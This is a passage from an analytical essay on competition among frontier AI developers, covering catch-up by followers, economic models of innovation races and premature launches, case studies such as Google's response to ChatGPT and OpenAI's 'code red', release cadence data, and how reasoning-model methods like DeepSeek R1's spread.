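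Some observers thought the head start had ended sooner. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made restricting Mythos pointless. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks after that estimate, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important tests.

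Kimi K3 was weak at hacking, however, scoring 32.2% in a British and American government assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In October, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Amodei's estimate therefore looks about right, and Uren's argument premature. But it's unclear how much Anthropic delayed followers by withholding Mythos, since they might have needed five or six months to match it even if it had been released on the first day.

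### Does a faster leader pull its rivals along?

Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors catch up, because each advance gives them something new to copy. They add that the American lead rested largely on chips and money before o1, but o1 drew attention to better methods, an area where Chinese companies could compete.

They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that is hard to write down, whereas AI spreads through papers, public access to models and hiring. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because frontier AI also needs huge investments. Epoch AI considers compute the most important factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

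The measured gaps support a weaker version of their argument. Followers have roughly kept pace as the frontier accelerated, as we should expect if the leader's progress helps them advance, but they haven't taken the lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

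Rich companies have had the same trouble. Meta, xAI and Google could read the same papers, study the same open models and hire the same researchers, and they had far more money than DeepSeek or Moonshot, but they still fell behind. Newman attributes this mostly to poor management. Meta studied R1 closely before releasing Llama 4 Maverick, which Cloutier and colleagues blame for ending the momentum that R1 had given open models.

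Google has mostly caught up with the leaders. In October, its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and three points below the two leading models. Mantell and Stewart say this is the closest Google has been to the frontier since February. A well-run follower can apparently get within a few months of the leader with a fraction of the leader's compute, but even Google hasn't had enough money to close the remaining gap.

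## What do companies do when a rival releases something better?

Economists disagree about whether a market's leader or a challenger has more reason to build a better product. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow argued that the challenger does. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a year from the only product in its market, and a better product would earn $150 million a year for whichever company sold it. A challenger that invented it would gain $150 million a year, but the leader would gain only $50 million, because the new product would replace its old one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

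Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent has a stronger incentive than a challenger to invent the better product first, because a monopoly earns more than two competitors do together. Suppose the incumbent would earn $150 million a year if it invented the product first and kept its monopoly. If the challenger invented it first, the two would compete, and the incumbent would earn $40 million a year and the challenger $60 million. Inventing the product first is then worth $110 million a year to the incumbent (150 minus 40), but only $60 million to the challenger.

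Which view is right depends on how certain the threat is. An incumbent that is sure a challenger will succeed gains nothing by protecting its old product. But Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the replacement effect still applies when nobody knows who will make the discovery or when, because the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until the discovery is made. This seems to have happened in the disk drive industry, where Josh Lerner found in 1997 that companies trailing the leader in storage density were more likely than the leader to improve their drives.

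AI models lose their value quickly whether or not their owner replaces them. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says companies earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A leader therefore has little reason to delay a new model to protect profits from its old one. Google in 2022 was an exception, because a good chatbot threatened its search engine.

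### When does a follower give up?

A company that is behind may do better to quit the race. In 1983, Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues analysed races for a patent in which each company can watch the other's progress. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million. The leader still needs $40 million of research to win it and the follower needs $70 million, so either could make a profit alone. If the leader can always speed up in time to finish first, the follower expects to lose whatever it spends, so it drops out immediately, even though it isn't far behind. The leader can then slow down.

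The follower stays in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, either with one big discovery or by making progress that the leader notices too late. In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled a race that included luck. In their model, companies try hardest when they are level, and a follower tries less the further it falls behind.

AI companies can hide their progress better than most of these models assume. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 model of competing AI developers, assumes that rivals see a company's new abilities only after a delay, and finds that a longer delay lets the company build a larger lead before anyone can respond. Secrecy should also help a follower, which can prepare to leapfrog the leader without alerting it.

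Companies at the frontier often overtake one another. GPT-4 had the best score on Epoch AI's index for about a year, but first place has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder). The median time in first place has been about seven weeks. A company that expects another chance at first place within a few months has little reason to give up.

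Falling behind may also make a company reckless before it quits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe development helped them catch up. Players who were behind chose it more often. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment is only weak evidence about companies, because their managers answer to investors, customers and courts.

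### Why launch before the product is ready?

Preemption means acting earlier than one would like because a rival may otherwise act first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, shows when preemption leads AI companies to launch too early.

In one model, two identical companies each have a finished AI product and can launch it now or in the next period. With probability λ, the product is dangerous. A safe product earns 1 per period if its owner has the market to itself. A dangerous one costs its owner *L* in liability, and the owner then withdraws it. A company that waits can test its product first.

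Companies that launch together split the market equally. If only one launches now and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market, a share *k*, after the other arrives. The two products may have the same dangers, because companies build them in similar ways.

Choi and colleagues first suppose that testing always finds a danger. Launching now then teaches the companies nothing that they couldn't learn by waiting. The expected profit from serving the whole market in the first period is

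*E*ₛ = (1 − λ) − λ*L*.

When this is negative, the two companies together would do best to wait. But each also considers what it would gain by getting in first:

*E*ₚ = δ × (chance that both products are safe) × (*k* − ½),

where δ is the importance of the second period relative to the first. The formula includes the chance that both are safe because the larger market share matters only if the companies end up competing.

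Suppose the market is worth $1 billion per period, the chance of danger is 20%, and the liability is $4.5 billion. Launching now has an expected loss of $100 million in the first period (0.8 × $1 billion minus 0.2 × $4.5 billion). If both periods count equally and the chance that both products are safe is 72%, each company can expect these total profits, in millions of dollars:

| Share kept by the first to launch | Both launch now | Both wait | Launch now, rival waits | Wait, rival launches now |
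|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 390 | 440 | 484 | 296 |
| 60% | 390 | 440 | 412 | 368 |
| 55% | 390 | 440 | 376 | 404 |

With a 70% share, a company earns more by launching now whatever its rival does: $484 million against $440 million if the rival waits, and $390 million against $296 million if the rival launches. Both companies therefore launch and earn $390 million each, $50 million less than if both had waited. With a 55% share, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so both wait.

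With a 60% share, each company wants to do what the other does, so it waits if it expects the other to wait and launches if it fears the other will launch. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

In general, both companies launch early if *E*ₚ is larger than the expected loss. If *E*ₚ is between half the expected loss and all of it, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do, because companies that launch together share the market and therefore the liability. A race is more likely when the products are more similar, since similar products are more often safe at the same time.

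Competition can also make companies wait too long. Suppose the two products always have the same dangers, and testing can miss them. If one company launches, the other can learn whether its own product is safe without launching it. With a 60% share and the numbers above, waiting is the better response to a rival's launch if the chance of danger exceeds about 21%. If neither company wants to go first, products that would have been worth trying may stay unused.

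Ramp's data suggest that *k* isn't much above half among business customers, many of whom pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. But managers act on the market share they expect, and may overestimate it. The model also starts with two finished products, so it explains hurried launches rather than faster research.

A company may also hurry because it distrusts its rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a company launches as soon as being first is worth more to it than being second. Let *V* be the value of the market, *I* the cost of launching, *D* the damage from an unsafe system, and π the chance that a company's system is safe. The company launches when *V* reaches

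(*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

If the cost is 10 and both systems have a 50% chance of being safe, a company waits until the market is worth 20. If it thinks its rival's system has only a 40% chance of being safe, and an unsafe system would cause damage of 50, it launches when the market is worth 10, because it believes launching first protects everybody from the rival's system. When each company believes the other's system is less likely to be safe than its own, both launch early, and at least one of them is wrong.

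### ChatGPT and Google's code red

A company can react to a rival's release by bringing a launch forward, moving staff and compute between projects, cutting testing short, or starting new research. An earlier launch gets a finished model to customers sooner but doesn't improve it. Moving staff and compute helps one project but takes them away from another. Only shorter testing and new research affect how safe or capable the models become.

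OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search, as Goldman (2025) recalls in Fortune. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21.

Google could move this quickly because it already had the technology. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had presented in 2021. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google executives had told staff that wrong answers could hurt the company's reputation more than a start-up's. Their caution fits Arrow's argument, since Google had a successful product to lose. After ChatGPT, a rival was threatening that product anyway, so Google's haste fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument.

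Google also reassigned staff and seems to have shortened its checks. The New York Times reported that the company had moved people from research and from trust and safety to new AI products, and that it planned a fast track for ethical reviews. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation in which her team said Bard wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority.

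New research took longer. In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined group built the Gemini models. The first came out in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT. Google would probably have built a better model anyway, but the merger is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how Google organised its research.

### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's promise

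DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, according to the release calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive in a social media post and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31.

OpenAI had already planned to release o3-mini before R1 came out. Altman said on January 17, three days before R1's release, that o3-mini was finished and would ship in about two weeks, and it arrived on schedule. OpenAI announced the larger o3 model on December 20, 2024, but didn't release it until April 16, 2025, almost four months later, according to Epoch AI's records.

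OpenAI may have brought forward smaller products or features, but the release dates of its main reasoning models are not evidence that it did. The dates also don't suggest that OpenAI cut testing short, since Altman, in his first post, had thanked the outside safety researchers who tested o3-mini. Meta's "war rooms" are better evidence of new research than anything OpenAI did publicly that month.

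### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, according to Epoch AI's dates. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 149.8 for GPT-5.1. On December 1, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a code red and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

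In his "code red" memo, Sam Altman mainly moved people between projects. OpenAI put off work on advertising, shopping agents and Pulse, a more personal and proactive assistant, as MacRumors reported in *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* describes daily calls and temporary transfers between teams. Altman wanted to improve the product by making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. Bloomberg reports that he also told staff to delay work on autonomous agents, where new research might have mattered more.

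OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Its executives denied that it was a response to Gemini 3, saying they had been working on it for "many months" (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025). *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, Fortune, 2025) adds that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks. OpenAI must therefore have finished it before the code red.

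Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) reports that a journalist at The Verge heard OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward because of competitors. This doesn't contradict the account of the model's long development. If both are right, Gemini 3 moved the launch up by at most 20 days, from the end of December to the 11th, and had almost no effect on the model.

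Some evidence suggests that OpenAI gave up time it could have used. Some employees reportedly wanted to delay the release to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. This doesn't prove that anybody skipped a safety test. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company released models only after following its safety protocols.

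Outsiders may also have made too much of the phrase "code red". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had declared several before, whenever it wanted staff to concentrate on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 on Epoch AI's index, 0.3 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, a difference well within the margin of error.

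### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. Sixteen days is far too short to train a frontier model, so OpenAI could at most have changed the launch date. Its release calendar shows no clear sign that it did. GPT-5.3 Codex came out 56 days after GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 came 28 days later, and GPT-5.5 came 49 days after that, a longer gap than the one before GPT-5.4.

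OpenAI also had less commercial reason to hurry after Mythos Preview than after Gemini 3. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, so most of OpenAI's customers couldn't switch to it. Anthropic's public model that month, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.3 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.6.

But a rival's release can still undo the benefit of holding a model back. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a choice between releasing a model to everybody and giving it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. The benefit depends on the gap between the two sides' models rather than on how capable the newest model is, so it disappears if a competitor releases an equally strong model to the public. GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview, scoring three points lower on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI could therefore affect Anthropic's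 plan without changing its own schedule.

### Are releases coming faster?

Four cases are too few to show whether the whole industry has changed its pace. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 major releases by seven companies between March 2023 and mid-July 2026 and measures the average number of days between them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven companies | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
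| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |

Segreto attributes the industry's short gaps between releases largely to the number of companies. If eight companies each release a model every month or two, a new one appears almost every week. This explains why the industry's gap is much shorter than any single company's, but it explains much less of the change since 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model about every 55 days in 2024 and about every 16 days in 2026, or 3.4 times as often. Across all seven companies, the gap between releases fell from 29 days to eight, so models came out 3.6 times as often. If the other five companies had stayed at their 2024 pace, the gap would still have fallen to about 13 days. Those five account for the rest of the drop, partly because newcomers such as Moonshot began releasing models and partly because established companies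 released more often.

Companies can also shorten the gaps between releases by dividing their progress into smaller steps. The average gap equals the gain per release divided by the gain per year, so it shrinks when each release improves less or when progress speeds up. The next table applies this formula to Epoch AI's scores for each company's main models, leaving out small and "Pro" versions.

| First and last model | Releases after the first | Average gap | Points per release | Points per year |
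|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (February–November 2025) | 4 | 68 days | 1.9 | 10 |
| Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 (November 2025–June 2026) | 4 | 49 days | 2.8 | 21 |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 (April–December 2025) | 3 | 80 days | 2.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 (December 2025–April 2026) | 3 | 44 days | 1.6 | 13 |

Anthropic's average gain per release grew while the time between releases shrank, so smaller gains can't explain its faster releases. Much of the increase in average gain comes from Opus 4.6, which gained almost six points. Without it, the average gain in the second period was 1.8 points, about the same as before. At OpenAI, smaller gains explain roughly half of the drop in time between releases, and faster progress explains the other half.

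These figures are rough because Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model is wider than most of the steps. Fable 5, for example, scored 161, with a range from 158 to 169. The figures also depend on which models are counted. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 less than a month later. OpenAI called GPT-5.1 more intelligent, but it scored slightly lower than GPT-5. If GPT-5.1 is left out, the two short gaps become one gap of four months.

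OpenAI's gains per release have since grown again. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166, according to Lee. That is a gain of about seven points in the two releases after GPT-5.5, which came more than two months apart on average. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Globaia), ten points more than Lee reported for Fable 5.1 two months earlier. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models, which can move older scores by a few points, but that wouldn't be enough to make these gains small.

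Segreto expects the time between releases to shorten more slowly. Companies used to save their improvements for one big annual model and now release them a few at a time, a change they can make only once. Further shortening must come mostly from faster progress, unless companies are willing to release improvements that few customers would notice.

Whether AI releases appear to be speeding up can depend on which ones are counted, so claims about release frequency mean little without that information. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) counts every model from the major companies and finds about 20 a month since November 2025, with no upward trend. Gains of at least three points in the best Artificial Analysis score came only about every three and a half months. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which also includes variants, shows an OpenAI release every four days on average,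 compared with every 35 days in Segreto's count of main models.

### Releases in the same week

Companies often release models within days of each other. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, February 5, 2026. Zhipu followed with GLM-5 on February 11, Alibaba with Qwen 3.5 on February 16, and Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this cluster to the Lunar New Year, when people in China spend more time online. DeepSeek had attracted enormous attention at the same time in 2025, so its Chinese competitors expected one another to launch then and prepared for it. This explains the timing well for Alibaba and Zhipu, but poorly for American companies, which don't offer their models in China. They may not have wanted their competitors to have the news to themselves for a week, or the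 dates may have coincided by chance. With a major release every eight days on average, some are bound to fall close together.

### Are only some companies speeding up?

Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, suggested in June 2026 that release dates could show whether AI was speeding up its own development. If it was, companies with the best AI should release models and products more and more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

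SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim the next day by counting major models from five companies. In the year to June 2026, Anthropic released six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Since the count began, Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Google's was flat until a burst of releases in the spring of 2026, and DeepSeek's was steady.

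The figure for Meta is wrong because it leaves out Muse Spark. Epoch AI's records show that Meta released the model on April 8, 2026, and that it scored 154.6, within half a point of Google's best model at the time. Segreto also missed the release, and cited Meta's supposed fifteen months without a frontier model as an example of falling behind.

SwiftAlerts also left out Moonshot, whose releases sped up a great deal. After Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, Moonshot took 82 days to release K2.5, another 83 for K2.6, 53 for K2.7 Code and 34 for K3. Zhipu's releases show no such trend, but its best score rose by almost twelve points between September 2025 and June 2026, or about 17 points a year. If companies with far less compute than Anthropic or OpenAI can speed up too, faster releases don't prove that a company has an unusually strong AI-assisted research loop. SwiftAlerts itself says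 that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern.

Google is the clearest case of a company whose release dates gave the wrong impression, because it made almost as much progress as OpenAI with fewer major releases. Mollick noted in the summer that Google hadn't released a frontier model for some time, and Segreto found that its average gap between releases had grown in 2026. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156. By October, Gemini 4 Argon was only three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the index, according to Mantell and Stewart.

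## Does competition make the technology itself advance faster?

Launching a model early doesn't make it better. If a company responds to a rival by releasing a model in May instead of June, a chart of public test scores will show a burst of progress that spring. But if the company's next model still arrives in December with the abilities it would have had anyway, the rival's success didn't make the technology advance faster.

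To find out whether competition sped up AI itself, we would need to know the counterfactual, which is how capable the best model would be today if the rival had not released its model. Suppose the best model now scores 170, would have scored 164 without the rival's release, and the field gains 1.5 points a month. The release then put the field four months ahead. If the lead is still four months a year later, the release produced a one-time gain, but if it has grown to eight months, the release also made progress faster.

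How much a rival speeds up progress depends on what we compare it with. If the rival had built the same model and kept it private, the best model in existence would be just as good, and the only difference would be that other companies had not reacted to it. If the rival had never existed, its models would not exist either, but its researchers and chips would probably be working for somebody else.

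### How reasoning models spread

Reasoning models are a good test case because most of the leading companies had them within six months. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI released an early version of the first well-known reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. It also reported that o1's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI didn't explain its training method, and it hid the raw chain of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage". Competitors therefore learned that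 the approach worked and where to use their compute, but not exactly how to reproduce it.

| Company | Model | Release | Days after o1-preview | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 0 | The effect of more training and longer thinking |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 | That it trained the model to write out its thinking |
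| DeepSeek | R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 | Its training method, failed attempts and model weights |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 | Its general aims, but no training recipe |

Google built its model on Gemini 2.0 Flash, released earlier the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024). Willison's *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (2024) quotes the short description of the model's training in Google's documentation. Anthropic took a somewhat different path, building one model that could answer either immediately or after long reasoning and focusing less on competition problems and more on the work businesses do, according to its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025).

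Among the followers' models, DeepSeek's R1 came closest to OpenAI's o1. On Epoch AI's index, the December version of o1 scores 141, R1 scores 139, and the January version of Google's model scores 134, according to its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)*. DeepSeek also revealed the most about its methods.

### How DeepSeek made R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek's researchers trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model, without showing it any human examples of good reasoning. The model wrote several answers to each question, and simple rules scored them, mainly by checking whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right or whether a program passed its tests.

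The training procedure compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so training makes the right one more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This method is called group relative policy optimisation. It saves compute because it doesn't need a second large model to estimate how good each answer is.

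R1-Zero's score in the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of word pieces to thousands, and it began to go back over earlier steps without being programmed to. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

To make R1, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and retrained the base model on all 800,000. A final round of reinforcement learning covered reasoning and general helpfulness.

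They also described two approaches that had disappointed them. One scored every step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, but it was hard to define a step or to tell whether it was correct. The other searched through many possible continuations, as computer programs do in chess, but text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can. A competitor that read this could avoid spending months on the same problems.

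The reasoning stage cost only $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The method still depended on a strong base model. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a smaller open model with 32 billion parameters, the resulting model solved only 47% of the competition problems. QwQ, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already released, solved 50%.

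### Were the others already working on it?

Several companies had the main ingredients before September 2024. DeepSeek had already published its training procedure and used it for mathematics. In July, Google presented AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Decoder describes Google DeepMind research on giving a model more compute while it answers, which could be over four times as efficient when the amount depended on the task's difficulty. Anthropic's models already produced some hidden thinking text, though *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* says OpenAI took this much further.

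Three weeks after o1 appeared, Bloomberg's *Google Is Working on Reasoning AI, Chasing OpenAI’s Efforts* (2024) reported that several Google teams had made progress on similar software in recent months. Some people at DeepMind worried that they had fallen behind, but they were less worried than after ChatGPT's release. The information came from anonymous insiders, who might have wanted Google to look less surprised than it was. Still, Google must have had some relevant work under way before o1's release in September.

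Competitors also had some warning. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's researchers thought they were close to human-level reasoning. By then Google had its own reason to look for a new method. It had reportedly struggled to improve Gemini 2.0 much by adding more training data, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1*.

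In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a technical explanation for why the method spread so quickly. He wrote that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many others had found in 2024 that this kind of training greatly improved models' performance in mathematics and programming. Companies had spent so little on it that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a good pre-trained model could therefore build a reasoning model, at least for a while. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down R1. But DeepSeek's own cost figure supports him on this point.

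The dates also show that o1 could easily have influenced R1. Amodei says DeepSeek trained its base model in November and December 2024, so R1's reasoning stage must have come after o1's release. DeepSeek's researchers credit o1 as the first model to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and they used it as the standard to match. OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that its web data would include some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for the journal *Nature*, couldn't be certain that DeepSeek hadn't copied, but said other groups' replications suggested that its method worked without doing so.

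The release of o1 most likely brought competitors' reasoning models forward by some months, by showing that an approach they were already exploring deserved much more effort. They probably would not have needed years to find it on their own, since many of them had the ingredients and the first experiments were cheap.

R1 may have sped up work outside the leading AI companies more than work inside them. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning for language models might owe something to R1. Its effect on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is uncertain. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that these companies could apply DeepSeek's discoveries with far more chips, unless they had already made the same discoveries privately.

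### Did progress speed up when reasoning models arrived?

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had accelerated, using four measures: its own general index, METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, an index built from several mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a programming test. Progress on the first three had sped up compared with a single straight trend since 2023.

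Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a particular date. A more flexible curve almost always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the general index, it began with models released up to June 2024 and predicted the following six months. It then added one data point at a time, predicting again after each.

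Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI also checked whether the higher number of releases had produced this result, and the conclusion held. In one version of the check, it filled in the days between record-breaking models with a straight line, so that releasing the same progress in smaller steps wouldn't look like acceleration.

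The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. On individual measures, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data don't clearly show a sudden change of pace. Epoch AI tested how firm the ranking was by leaving out one observation or a short stretch of data at a time, but it describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

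WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. It also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

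We would expect this acceleration if competition sped up the field, but also if a better method became available to everyone. OpenAI showed what was possible, other companies hurried to match it, and each improvement put pressure on the rest. But even a company without competitors would have improved faster after discovering that reinforcement learning worked so well. Epoch AI divided the models by whether they reasoned, not by how much competition their developers faced, so its result can't separate the two explanations.

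Even the technical cause of the acceleration isn't clear, because around the same time companies began to use more reinforcement learning, give models more compute while answering, and train them to write out their reasoning. In its earlier estimate, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1. If that date is right, pressure from o1 can't have started it, but the date comes from a trend fitted to a small number of leading models and could easily be off by a few months.

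### Does competition bring in more money and compute?

Competition could also speed up progress without spreading any ideas. When one company succeeds, investors become convinced that AI will be profitable, so its competitors raise more money too, and all the companies buy more compute.

A cheap new method can also increase spending. Amodei gives the example of an improvement that halves the cost of training. A company that had planned to spend $10 million could now get the same model for $5 million, but he expects it to still spend $10 million and get a better model. Investors seemed to expect lower spending after R1, when chip maker Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei predicted that several companies would soon match DeepSeek's models cheaply while spending much more on stronger ones.

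In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much progress extra compute produces, using METR's measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, growing about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total research compute grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

In their model, extra compute helps in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more experiments, which lead to better methods. Let γ measure how strongly task length responds to a larger training run, and let λ/β measure how much faster methods improve when experimental compute grows faster. Then

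growth in task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute.

For OpenAI, the two growth rates are almost equal, so γ × (1 + λ/β) is close to 1. If compute grew half as fast, task length would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

Under the formula, if a rival's success makes every company double its compute once, and compute then goes back to growing at the old rate, task length eventually ends up twice what it would have been. This is a one-time gain of seven months of progress. For the pace to stay higher, compute has to keep growing faster than the old rate.

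Two quantities that both grow steadily will look related even if neither affects the other. Whitfill and his co-authors therefore compared small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used much the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single relationship between compute and task length explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers used compute. However, the comparison covers only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

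The formula also assumes that compute limits the search for better methods and that extra research labour doesn't matter. That assumption looks weaker now. METR judged that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of it. Epoch AI also found that task length began growing faster with reasoning models, whereas Whitfill and colleagues start from a steady trend. Compute is important, but progress can speed up without a matching increase in compute growth.

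If compute growth slows from about 2028, as it does in OpenAI's own spending projections, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. If competition keeps investment growing, it could bring these abilities forward by roughly these amounts. But a monopoly with a very profitable product might also invest heavily, and no one knows how much less it would spend.

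Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, the same rate at which OpenAI's research compute grew before R1. This comparison gives no sign that R1 sped up or slowed investment. But the two figures measure different things, so the comparison could easily miss a modest change.

### What competition wastes

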